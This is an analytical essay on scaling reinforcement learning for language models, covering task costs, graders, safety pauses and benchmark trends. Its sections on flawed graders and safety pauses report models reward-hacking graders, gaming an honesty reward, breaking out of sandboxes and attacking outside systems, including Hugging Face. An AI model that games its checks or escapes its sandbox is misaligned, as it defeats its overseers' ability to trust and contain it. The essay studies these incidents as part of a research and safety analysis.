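Mechanize's estimate can't apply to all RL. DeepSeek's reported budget for DeepSeek-V3.2 was at least 279,000 chip hours, or about $560,000 at $2 an hour, which is about $7 for each of its 85,000 tasks. Mechanize benefits from a higher figure because it makes expensive tasks look worthwhile, but long coding tasks with many rollouts do take far more compute than a search question. The gap of more than 300-fold shows that the number of tasks only loosely limits the size of a run. A company can use much more compute on the tasks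 it has by having the model make more and longer attempts, as long as the model still fails some of them.

Figures for total spending are less reliable. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC, an investor, estimated in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year, and expected spending by AI companies to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even fivefold growth from $90 million would give only $450 million. Wing VC counted purchases from outside firms for coding and computer use, while the $1 billion figure may have included other fields too. SemiAnalysis thinks OpenAI spends more on data than Anthropic but gives no total.

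Barber and Denain conclude that compute will remain by far the larger expense. This seems right for OpenAI, because $1 billion would be about 5% of the $19 billion it was projected to spend on research compute in 2026. It is less clear for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, so $1 billion would be about a quarter of that, though a smaller share of its 2026 spending.

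The interviewees didn't describe money as the main difficulty. One founder said experts were fairly easy to find, but managing them and checking their work was hard. Another interviewee worried about contractors who had a language model write the tasks. A company can double its budget for tasks faster than it can double the number of people who can recognise a bad one.

### Flawed graders

Bad tasks often have graders that a model can satisfy without doing the work. Exploiting such a grader is called reward hacking, and it becomes more of a problem as RL grows. Suppose one rollout in 1,000 passes this way. There is about a 10% chance of seeing it in 100 rollouts, but it should happen about ten times in 10,000. Training then makes the exploit more common, because it gets the same score as a real solution. On a hard task where every real attempt fails, the exploit may be the only success in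 its group and be reinforced most strongly. A grader that was good enough for a small run may therefore fail in a run a hundred times larger.

The model also becomes better at finding tricks as it learns. In Cursor's tasks with deleted features, Composer 2.5 once found a leftover file that still held traces of the deleted code and worked out part of the answer from it. In another case, it reconstructed someone else's code from a compiled copy. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring software and said such surprises result from creating synthetic tasks on a large scale. Generating tasks automatically thus eases the shortage of tasks but adds to the work of checking them.

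Anthropic had the same trouble on a larger scale. In February 2026, it discarded three days of RL on its model Mythos Preview, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model had started writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that had none, and it was gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to an earlier version of the model, changed the environments and resumed training.

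By that spring, Anthropic was making environments faster than it could vet and fix them. Software flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide about each. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and rebuilt the system behind them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and returned them to use only after repairs. Some flawed environments still got through, partly because reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

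Cheating in training wastes compute, and it may also make a model more dangerous. Anthropic tested this by deliberately training a large model on 80 real environments that it knew could be exploited. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other computer systems to complete tasks. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved that badly. Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause of such behaviour, but the experiment gives developers a strong reason to hold back environments they haven't checked, even when they have the chips to run them.

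### Experiments before a large run

Companies also need chips for experiments to find out which tasks, graders and settings work. Josh You warned that these experiments could use far more compute than the final run, but he had no figures for them, even from the more open companies.

Suppose a company tests 100 variations of its RL recipe at a thousandth of the final run's compute, then the best 20 at a hundredth and the best 3 at a tenth. These tests use 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 times the compute of the final run, or 0.6 in total. Compute that would have allowed a hundredfold increase in RL without the tests now allows only about a 62-fold increase. If the final RL run took the same share of research spending as OpenAI's final training runs did in 2024, which was less than a tenth, the increase would be less than tenfold.

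Small experiments alone aren't enough, because some problems appear only in long runs. Anthropic noticed only late in training that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to exploit its graders. Whenever a company scales RL up tenfold, it has to repeat at least some of its tests at the size of its earlier full runs. Josh You expected the cost of research to fall closer to the cost of the runs as the methods matured. If it didn't, he thought reasoning models might not scale as far as people hoped.

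### Runs held back for safety and security

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. At that point, its largest planned RL run was still on hold while it did smaller runs to see how the models behaved. The largest run restarted on 28 August under stricter security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

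Anthropic's models had also entered real computer systems during tests, because somebody had left an internet connection open. In response, the company paused its higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models for several weeks. By 31 August most of its RL had resumed, but some environments still needed human review. Both companies named their RL environments as a source of the problem (Fortune, 2026), so improving graders and improving security were partly the same task.

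OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI sent teams of agents to try to break out of its research systems, and they found several ways to do so, including previously unknown software flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that RL restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI had by then barred internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

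These two pauses, which lasted 25 days in total, delayed the use of OpenAI's chips without reducing their number. RL compute would have grown by a factor of 1.6 in 25 days if it had been growing tenfold every four months, but by a factor of only 1.1 if it had been growing fourfold a year. The delay was longer for the largest run and for the work that OpenAI first had to move to more secure systems.

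OpenAI now requires monitoring for all RL that involves tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of Astra. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the monitored inference, though this varies widely between workloads. If generating rollouts takes 70% of an RL run's chip time, monitoring adds about 14% to the compute for the whole run. This is small next to a tenfold increase, but it recurs in every monitored run.

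The delays that became public after October concern pretraining. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in the filing that it had put off pretraining a new base model for more than a month to protect its models from theft. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved its next pretraining run from November to January. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted this, and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its safety work by then. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build the next one. Delaying pretraining could in principle free chips for more RL on existing base models, but it also postpones RL on the new one.

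## How much capability the extra compute buys

By 2026, companies had enough tasks, at least in coding, to put far more compute into RL, and their chips could run it, though less efficiently than pretraining. The scale-up was worthwhile only if more RL compute produced more capable models. On OpenAI's curves for o1 and o3, each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points, so a hundredfold increase adds only about twice as many points as a tenfold increase.

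### What OpenAI's charts imply

OpenAI launched o1 with two charts of its AIME score, one plotted against RL compute and the other against the compute o1 used to think about each question. The original charts had no numbers on the compute axes, but Ord found a version with numbers, in which both axes span a factor of about 100. Over that range, more RL raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while longer thinking raised it from about 20% to 80%.

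The points lie close to a straight line when compute is on a logarithmic scale. RL therefore added about 16 points per tenfold increase, and longer thinking added 30. At the RL rate, the 60 points from 20% to 80% would take 3.6 orders of magnitude, or about 4,300 times as much RL. Ord treats the RL slope as exactly half the other one, which gives four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times. Nobody can read the charts precisely enough to choose between the two numbers. With Ord's rounding, the exchange rate is

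k times as much RL ≈ √k times as much thinking per question

Increasing RL compute 10-fold then improves capability as much as increasing thinking about 3-fold, and increasing RL compute 10,000-fold improves it as much as increasing thinking 100-fold.

Ord checked this rate against later comparisons. In OpenAI's o3 chart, scores rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase. In another OpenAI chart, o3 matches o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, which is what the formula predicts given that o3 had ten times as much RL compute.

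The third comparison is weaker because OpenAI hasn't published how GPT-5's RL compute compares with o3's. GPT-5 also matched o3 with about a third of the tokens, both on GPQA diamond and on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. That fits the formula if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL compute as o3, but the estimates given earlier allow anything from slightly less than o3 to 60 times as much.

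In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Denain objects that all this rests on a small number of data points, and that such slopes often depend on details outsiders can't see. He advises treating the 10,000-fold figure cautiously, which seems right for the exact number. The o3 chart makes it less likely that the o1 chart's slope was a fluke, but both charts come from OpenAI and show AIME scores.

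Ord extends the comparison to pretraining with the help of two earlier studies, one of them on board games. Both estimated that 100 times as much training compute is worth about 1,000 times as much inference. Two orders of magnitude of pretraining then equal three of inference and six of RL, so

k times as much RL ≈ ∛k times as much pretraining

Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. By this formula, a similar improvement from RL would take a million times as much RL compute. Ord calls this an educated guess, and it is much less certain than the comparison with inference because it combines slopes from different kinds of models and tasks.

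### Whether longer thinking could replace RL

The exchange rate only makes sense for tasks that the model can already solve by thinking longer. A model's score stops improving at some point however long it thinks, and RL can raise the level at which this happens. If the rate held everywhere, a company could skip most of its RL and let the model think longer instead. For example, Grok 4 probably had at least 10,000 times as much RL as some early version of itself, so that early version would match the finished model when given 100 times as many tokens, which seems unlikely.

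Epoch AI agrees that longer thinking often seems more efficient than more RL for such tasks, but points out that more RL also lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of thinking. Its example is the long software tasks that METR uses to measure how long a task AI systems can complete.

Ord attributes much of RL's value to longer thinking. He found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was noticeably better than its predecessor at equal length, but that a larger improvement came from its ability to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that training and longer thinking contributed about equally to this model's improvement. On either estimate, customers get the full benefit of RL only if someone pays for the longer answers each time.

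But that cost falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. In December, GPT-5.2 achieved the same score with about 5 million tokens, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. A one-time increase in RL can therefore produce an ability that is expensive to use at first and affordable a year or two later.

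One way to test whether RL lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before is to let it try each question many times and count the question as solved if any attempt is correct. If RL improves the score for single attempts but not for many attempts, it has mainly made the model more likely to give answers it could already find.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to play chess and then used RL to teach them chess puzzles. RL clearly improved the score for single attempts, but the score for 16 attempts stayed nearly flat in the larger models and sometimes fell a little. On hard puzzles, RL sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three choices, but it also strengthened wrong moves, which helps explain the flat 16-attempt score.

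Cursor had a better result with Composer 2, whose average score and best score out of several attempts both rose throughout RL, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. The order of training may explain part of the difference. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that was trained on worked solutions and then with RL on the same questions. RL raised its score with one attempt but slightly lowered its score with 32. When the same base model went straight to RL, both scores rose, perhaps because it still had to discover solutions itself.

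These tests use many separate attempts, whereas o1 and its successors improve mainly by thinking longer within one attempt. The tests show that RL can extend a model's capabilities, but they don't show how far 10 or 60 times as much RL would have extended o3's capabilities.

### Why RL might improve slowly

Ord had already suggested a possible cause in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He estimates that for most of a pretraining run, each token gives the model about 3 bits of information. In RL, a success-or-failure score gives at most 1 bit per rollout, which requires a 50% success rate. At a 10% success rate, it gives 0.47 bits. A rollout of 10,000 tokens therefore gives at most 0.0001 bits per token, at least 30,000 times less than pretraining. With a million tokens per rollout, it gives at least 3 million times less.

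Ord warns that these are upper limits on what a model can learn, and that a bit about whether a solution works may be worth more than a bit about the wording of a comment on the internet. There is also a mathematical problem with using them to explain the slope. Suppose a model's score rises by b points for each tenfold increase in useful compute, and only a fraction e of the compute C is useful. Then

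score = a + b log₁₀(eC) = (a + b log₁₀ e) + b log₁₀ C

Waste lowers the whole line by a fixed amount, but each tenfold increase in compute still adds b points. The line becomes flatter only if e falls as training continues.

Extra compute can improve a model more slowly when rollouts get longer during training. DeepSeek's chart for R1-Zero shows the average rollout growing roughly linearly from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps, while each rollout still received a single score. If rollout length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so a hundred times as much compute allows only ten times as many steps. If the model's score depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be with rollouts of constant length.

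Longer rollouts could thus explain a factor of two, but Ord estimates that RL's slope is only a third as steep as pretraining's. A shortage of good tasks may explain some of the remaining gap, since a model learns less from a task each time it repeats it. That part of the gap should shrink as RL grows. When RL compute was cheap, spending heavily on tasks made little sense, but a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on compute has good reason to pay for better tasks.

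### A curve with a ceiling

A straight line can't continue forever on a test with a maximum score. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied what happens further along the curve. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly comparing RL methods on a model with 8 billion parameters, and combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. Every 100 steps they tested the model on 1,000 mathematics problems that they had kept out of the training set. The results followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

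R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after an amount C of RL compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling R would approach with unlimited compute. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steep the curve is.

The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek had spent on R1-Zero, though on newer chips and a much smaller model. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and the results from the rest of the run stayed close to the curve's prediction. The table below uses the fitted values, A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and M = 10,909 GPU-hours. Its last column assumes a starting score of zero, so the figures there are upper limits.

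| RL compute, in GPU-hours | Share of the total gain | Points still to gain, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% | 51 |
| 10,000 | 46% | 35 |
| 20,000 | 74% | 17 |
| 50,000 | 93% | 4.5 |
| 100,000 | 98% | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1 |

Going from 5,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours produces 72% of the total gain. Another tenfold increase, to 500,000, adds only 7% of the total, or at most about 4 points. A company that extrapolated from the middle of this curve would greatly overestimate the gain from its spare chips. Ord thinks the points on OpenAI's o1 charts probably come from the middle of such a curve.

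Early data also make it hard to tell where the ceiling is. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual curve for pretraining, to the same first half of the run, they got a ceiling of 100%, compared with 64.5% from the sigmoid, which turned out to be about right. OpenAI's charts contain far fewer points than this run, so we can't tell from them how soon o3 would have stopped improving.

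However, this ceiling applies only to one model, one set of problems and one training recipe. In an earlier version of the recipe, using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Larger batches and longer rollouts also raised it. Increasing the rollout limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens moved the ceiling from 61% to 64.5%, but the model then needed more than four times as much compute to make half of its gain. A developer close to a ceiling can often raise it by changing the training setup.

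This supports another of Epoch AI's objections to Ord. Epoch AI read ScaleRL's slope as more than twice that of GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek's R1. If OpenAI had found an improvement of this size after o1, 100 times as much RL would have helped about as much as 100 times as much thinking at inference. OpenAI had little reason to look for such improvements while RL was a small part of its training costs. But the ScaleRL experiments were much smaller than OpenAI's runs, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the slope of its own RL improved that much.

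A company also has to decide how to use extra compute within the RL stage. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) divides it into the number of problems per batch, rollouts per problem and updates. In about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments, the best number of rollouts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. In one set, 512 rollouts per problem worked better than 2,048. More rollouts mainly made the model more reliable on easy problems and helped it find rare successes on hard ones. Cheng and colleagues argue that this levelling off is to be expected when the base model and the problems stay the same. Adding chips eventually stops helping if the problems don't change, even when all the chips are in use.

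### Dividing compute between pretraining and RL

Improving the base model is another way to raise the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues also trained Llama 4 Scout, a larger Meta model that uses 17 billion parameters per token. Its fitted ceiling was 71%, compared with 64.5% for the best runs of the smaller model, and it outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute. In this case, the larger model was by far the better use of the chips, even though it needs more arithmetic per token.

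More pretraining of the same base model helps too. Before building Composer 2, Cursor gave three copies of a smaller Alibaba coding model different amounts of continued pretraining, then the same brief fine-tuning and the same RL. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* shows that the copies that predicted code better before RL also scored higher after it. Pretraining and RL are complements, so a company that moved all its chips from one to the other would lose some of the gain it hoped for.

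Shen and colleagues tried to find the best balance. They trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games and ran RL on 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining. Their law for the score after RL is

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next move in human games, and f(L) is the score the model reaches with a fixed reference amount of RL compute, C₀. C is the RL compute used. The slope g is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in C, and it depends on the number of parameters N and pretraining tokens T. Models with lower loss scored higher after RL, and models pretrained on more tokens gained more from each tenfold increase.

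In the fitted law, the best share of compute for RL rises with the budget, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. This direction makes sense, because when the base model is weak, it is better to improve it first. The same two relationships appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. But the largest budget in the calculation was 10²¹ FLOP, about 1/100,000 of the compute used in the largest training runs of early 2025.

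Ord's rough exchange rate leads to a similar answer. Suppose each tenfold increase in RL adds g points and each tenfold increase in pretraining adds p points. If a company divides a fixed budget between them, the best share for RL is

g / (g + p)

Ord estimates that RL needs three times as many orders of magnitude of compute as pretraining for the same gain. That means p = 3g, which gives an RL share of 25%. The next table shows what a company gains by raising its RL share above 1%. The unit is the gain from a tenfold increase in RL compute, or about 16 points on OpenAI's AIME charts.

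| RL's share of the budget | Gain from more RL | Loss from less pretraining | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.12 | +0.88 |
| 25% | 1.40 | 0.36 | +1.04 |
| 50% | 1.70 | 0.89 | +0.81 |
| 90% | 1.95 | 2.99 | −1.03 |

Most of the benefit comes from raising RL's share of compute from 1% to 10%. A company that puts 90% of its compute into RL ends up with a worse model than it had at 1%, despite using 90 times as much RL compute. If better methods doubled RL's slope, the best share for RL would rise to 40%.

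The agreement with the chess experiments may be a coincidence, since Ord's rate is a guess based on other tasks. The best share given by the formula applies to whichever resource is scarce. If chip time is scarce, RL should get a quarter of the chip hours, but at a fifth of pretraining's utilisation it would perform only about 6% of the FLOP.

Companies can have good reasons to go above these shares. The table assumes that the same budget must also cover training a new base model, but a company that already has one can spend more on RL and only delay the next base model. RL can also teach skills that are rare in ordinary text, such as working with tools for hours. A company may want those skills even if pretraining on the same chips would have raised a mathematics score more. Cursor had strong reasons to spend most of its compute on later training because it needed a coding specialist and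 could use a base model that Moonshot had already paid for.

Starting RL on a weak base model is less promising. In *RL Excursions During Pre-Training*, RL raised the grade-school mathematics score of a model pretrained on only 4 billion tokens from 2% to 18%. But on competition problems, models trained with RL alone never gained as much as models that had also learned from worked solutions, even at the end of pretraining. On the earliest versions of the model, whether RL helped at all could depend on the random numbers used in training.

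### What the early-2025 headroom was worth

Ord's slope gives a rough estimate of how much capability companies could gain from the one-time scale-up. The RL compute used for o3 could have grown by a factor of perhaps 10 to 60 before matching the largest training run, and that used for o1 by a factor of possibly as much as 630.

| Increase in RL compute | AIME points at 16 per tenfold increase | Equivalent increase in thinking | Equivalent increase in pretraining |
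|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 16 | 3.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 30 times | 24 | 5.5 times | 3.1 times |
| 60 times | 28 | 7.7 times | 3.9 times |
| 630 times | 45 | 25 times | 8.6 times |

The AIME column can't be taken literally. On OpenAI's chart, o3 already scored about 88%, so it could gain only about 12 more points, less than a single tenfold increase in compute would add. The other two columns avoid this limit, but they depend on Ord's exchange rates, and his rate for pretraining is especially uncertain.

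If the last column is accurate, o3's headroom was worth as much as multiplying pretraining compute by 2.2 to 3.9. The largest training runs were growing fourfold a year, so this equals about seven months to a year of ordinary growth. Better methods may have made RL's slope twice as steep, in which case the same headroom was worth about one to two years of growth. That would be a substantial gain from chips that companies already had, but much less than one might expect from factors of 10 to 60.

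We can't infer from these results how much extra compute would improve performance on other tasks. Mathematics is easy to grade and was among the subjects that companies chose for RL. Even closely related fields have different curves. Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and coding together and fitted a curve to each. On those curves, the increase from 2,000 to 20,000 GPU-hours produced about 66% of the total gain in mathematics but only 39% in coding, where the model had made more of its gain earlier.

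Ord suspects that RL makes models much better at the tasks they are trained on but helps less with everything else. He points to DeepMind's game-playing programs, which became far better than people at one game but usually got worse at learning another. Pretraining, by contrast, covers thousands of subjects that developers never had in mind. DeepSeek's experiment with synthetic tasks is some evidence against the strongest version of this view.

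In the ScaleRL experiments, some runs with small batches kept improving on new problems from the same collection as the training problems, while their scores on outside benchmarks stalled. A company tracking only the scores on the new problems would have thought the extra compute was still helping.

RL could also improve a model more in a new subject than in mathematics, because a model that has never practised a subject is still at the bottom of its learning curve. Epoch AI thinks much of the work after o3 went into such subjects. If a 60-fold increase over o3's RL compute were divided equally among six subjects, each would get ten times as much as o3's entire RL stage. The size of the gain depends on how steeply performance rises with RL compute in each subject, and the companies that have measured those curves have published almost none of them.

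## Whether the reallocation produced a jump

A jump in capability is progress well above the earlier trend within a short time. It can be a one-time rise, after which models improve at the old rate, or a lasting increase in the rate. Moving existing chips to RL should produce only a one-time rise, because a company can move the same chips only once. But during the move, RL compute grows unusually fast and models improve faster too, so nobody can tell from scores in those months whether the higher rate will last.

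Suppose a company's score on a benchmark rises by 6 points a year for reasons unrelated to RL, and by another 2.7 points with each tenfold increase in RL compute. Its RL compute starts at a hundredth of the compute used in its largest training run and grows tenfold every four months. RL therefore adds 8 points a year, and the score rises by 14. After ten months, RL compute has caught up with the largest runs and can grow only as fast as they do, which is fourfold a year. RL then adds 1.6 points a year, and the score rises by 7.6. The table compares this company with one that has no overhang and increases its RL compute fourfold a year from the start.

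| Month | Points gained with the overhang | Points gained without it | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 11.7 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| 22 | 19.3 | 13.9 | 5.3 |
| 34 | 26.9 | 21.5 | 5.3 |

The company with the overhang improves almost twice as fast for ten months, then keeps a constant lead of 5.3 points. Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, suggested that the recent speed-up in AI might similarly be temporary, because companies were scaling up expensive methods from very low starting points.

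### The index before and after o1

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model. Its scale is arbitrary, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The table uses Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026, plus later scores for the newest models.

| From | To | Time between releases | Rise in points | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
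| GPT-4, March 2023 (126.2) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 (130.0) | 15 months | 3.8 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1, December 2024 (142.7) | 6 months | 12.7 | 26 |
| o1 | o3, April 2025 (147.1) | 4 months | 4.4 | 13 |
| o3 | GPT-5, August 2025 (150.0) | 4 months | 2.9 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 (167) | 13 months | 17 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra, rescored (169) | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 (174) | 2 months | 5 | 27 |

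The last row starts from a different score for Astra because Epoch AI changed its statistical method in the autumn. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. The rate in that row is very uncertain because it is calculated from two rounded numbers over 67 days.

Excluding that row, scores rose fastest with the first reasoning models. From o1 to o3, when RL compute increased tenfold, they rose only half as fast. The size of that gain is uncertain, because o1's 90% interval runs from 140.9 to 143.7 and o3's from 145.3 to 148.5, so it could have been two points or seven.

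Using release dates also distorts these rates. Suppose o1 and o3 were already as good as their released versions when OpenAI first presented them, in September and December 2024. Then the rise to o1 took less than three months, at a rate of 55 points a year, and the rate for the rise to o3 was about 16 points a year. The rates change a lot, but the rise to o1 is still much steeper than the rise to o3.

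Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record-setting models without reasoning and another to those with it. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6. In September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points higher, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. The data therefore seem to show both a jump and faster progress afterward. If the old line had continued to September 2026, it would have reached about 145, some 20 points below the reasoning line. Only 4.7 of those points come from the initial gap, and the rest from the steeper slope.

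Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more formally. It fitted eight kinds of curve to past scores and checked how well each predicted the next six months. On the ECI, an index of mathematics benchmarks and METR's measure of task length, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. The reasoning lines were two to three times as steep as the non-reasoning ones. But several smoothly accelerating curves also fitted well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

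A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which is not what companies have been training for. It also covers only about a year before reasoning models, which could be too little data to show a real change. The three measures that showed acceleration consist largely of mathematics and programming, where RL works best. That fits with RL having caused the acceleration, but it also means that the acceleration may be much weaker elsewhere.

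The timing is harder to reconcile with RL as the only cause. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration on the ECI to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. Non-reasoning models also sped up around then. Their record score rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months before April 2024, then from 127.6 to 137.6 by the release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025, or 11 points a year. The line of 6 points a year averages these two periods.

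The estimated pace in that slow period depends heavily on GPT-4's score, which has a 90% interval from 121 to 130. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, now gives GPT-4 a score of 122 instead of 126. With the lower score, progress before April 2024 was about 5 points a year instead of 1.3, still less than half the rate that followed. Non-reasoning models were therefore speeding up before reasoning models were available. Some of them may have had more RL in their post-training than earlier chat models, but companies haven't published enough to check. If 11 points a year is the right rate for comparison, reasoning models raised the pace by only about 3 points a year, and more of their effect was the rise in level.

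### The method and the chips it needed

Epoch AI measured the improvement in reasoning models as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have had to increase to match their performance. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the central estimate was about 10, with a range from 1 to 100. A tenfold gain is equivalent to 20 months of ordinary growth in the compute used for the largest training runs, and OpenAI achieved it with a small increase in training compute. On these benchmarks, it is plausibly a bigger improvement than the Transformer, the design used in nearly all language models.

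If training and longer thinking contributed equally, as Epoch AI found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each accounted for a factor of about 3. Even without extended thinking, that model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so part of the training effect comes from longer answers. With the longest thinking, the gain was four times as large on competition mathematics as on science questions. Reasoning models barely improved at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken.

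Epoch AI erred in the other direction by leaving out improvements in pretraining methods. Newer GPT models scored higher partly because of these improvements, so the fitted curve overstates the effect of compute, which probably makes the gain from reasoning look too small.

On the ECI, o1 scored 13.6 points higher than GPT-4o. If the two share a base model, that gain came from reasoning training and longer thinking together. DeepSeek's R1 scored 6.6 points higher than its base model, V3, which was released less than four weeks earlier. R1's RL used only about 5% as many chip hours as V3's pretraining. The true gain was probably larger, because V3 had already learned from an earlier version of R1.

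All this suggests that the new method mattered more than the number of chips a company moved to it, but the two are hard to separate. RL compute grew a thousandfold during the development of o1. The 13.6-point gain works out to 4.5 points per tenfold increase, and the next tenfold increase, from o1 to o3, brought 4.4. On this reading, the first reasoning models gained so much because their development included several tenfold increases in RL compute at once, while the return on each increase stayed about the same.

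The match is probably a coincidence. The earliest version of o1 already solved twice as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, so some of the 13.6 points came before the thousandfold increase. Part of the 4.4 points may also have come from a better base model. Redwood Research thinks o3 was built on GPT-4.1, which has an ECI score of 137.5, compared with about 129 for GPT-4o. Even if every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points, the early increases took almost no compute, so OpenAI could have produced o1 without much to spare. The steepest rise on the index is therefore poor evidence that a large overhang produces a jump.

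xAI offers a more direct test, because it claimed to have used as much compute for Grok 4's RL as for its pretraining. Grok 4 scored 146.9, nearly 8 points more than Grok 3 three months earlier. That is a large gain, but it only brought xAI level with o3, which had probably used far less RL compute. xAI had moved more chips to RL than anyone else was known to have done, and it still didn't set a record.

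### The slowdown expected in 2026

Josh You of Epoch AI expected RL to catch up with the largest training runs by about 2026, and thought progress might then slow. Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google knows whether their RL has caught up, but we can check the index for a slowdown.

The record rose by 12.6 points a year from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and by 16.4 points a year from then to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In the example with 2.7 points per tenfold increase, the rate falls to 7.6 points a year once RL has caught up. If the rate had fallen in January 2026, the record would have been about 161 when Astra came out, six points below Astra's score.

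Progress may even have sped up since then. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models up to June 2026, reaches about 168 in early November, with a 90% prediction interval up to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 was at the top of that range, about five months ahead of the line. Bogaart and colleagues warned that this was just one data point, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched it by 19 November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195*. However, both companies may simply have released unusually large models at the same time.

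You's forecast was only that progress "may" slow, so it has not failed. But the slowdown that many people expected once the overhang was used up had not appeared by November 2026. Models released that autumn reflect training decisions made months earlier, so if RL caught up with the largest runs only in the summer of 2026, any slowdown might not be visible until 2027.

### Why progress did not slow

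The simplest explanation is that most companies still had room to scale up RL. The forecast depended on RL compute growing tenfold every three to five months, but most public figures after o3 show slower growth. DeepSeek's RL ratio, for example, roughly doubled in eleven months, and at rates like that an overhang would last for years.

If headroom were the main reason for progress, companies that had already used theirs should have improved more slowly. The next table compares each company's best model in mid-August 2025 with its best a year later. Google's ratio comes from SemiAnalysis.

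| Company | RL or post-training relative to pretraining | Best score, August 2025 | Best score, August 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | About 100% (Grok 4) | 146.9 | 156.2 | 9.2 |
| Google | Probably under 5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 145.8 | 157.1 | 11.3 |
| OpenAI | 10 to 200% (GPT-5) | 150.0 | 161.7 | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek | About 5% (R1) | 142.0 | 155.2 | 13.2 |

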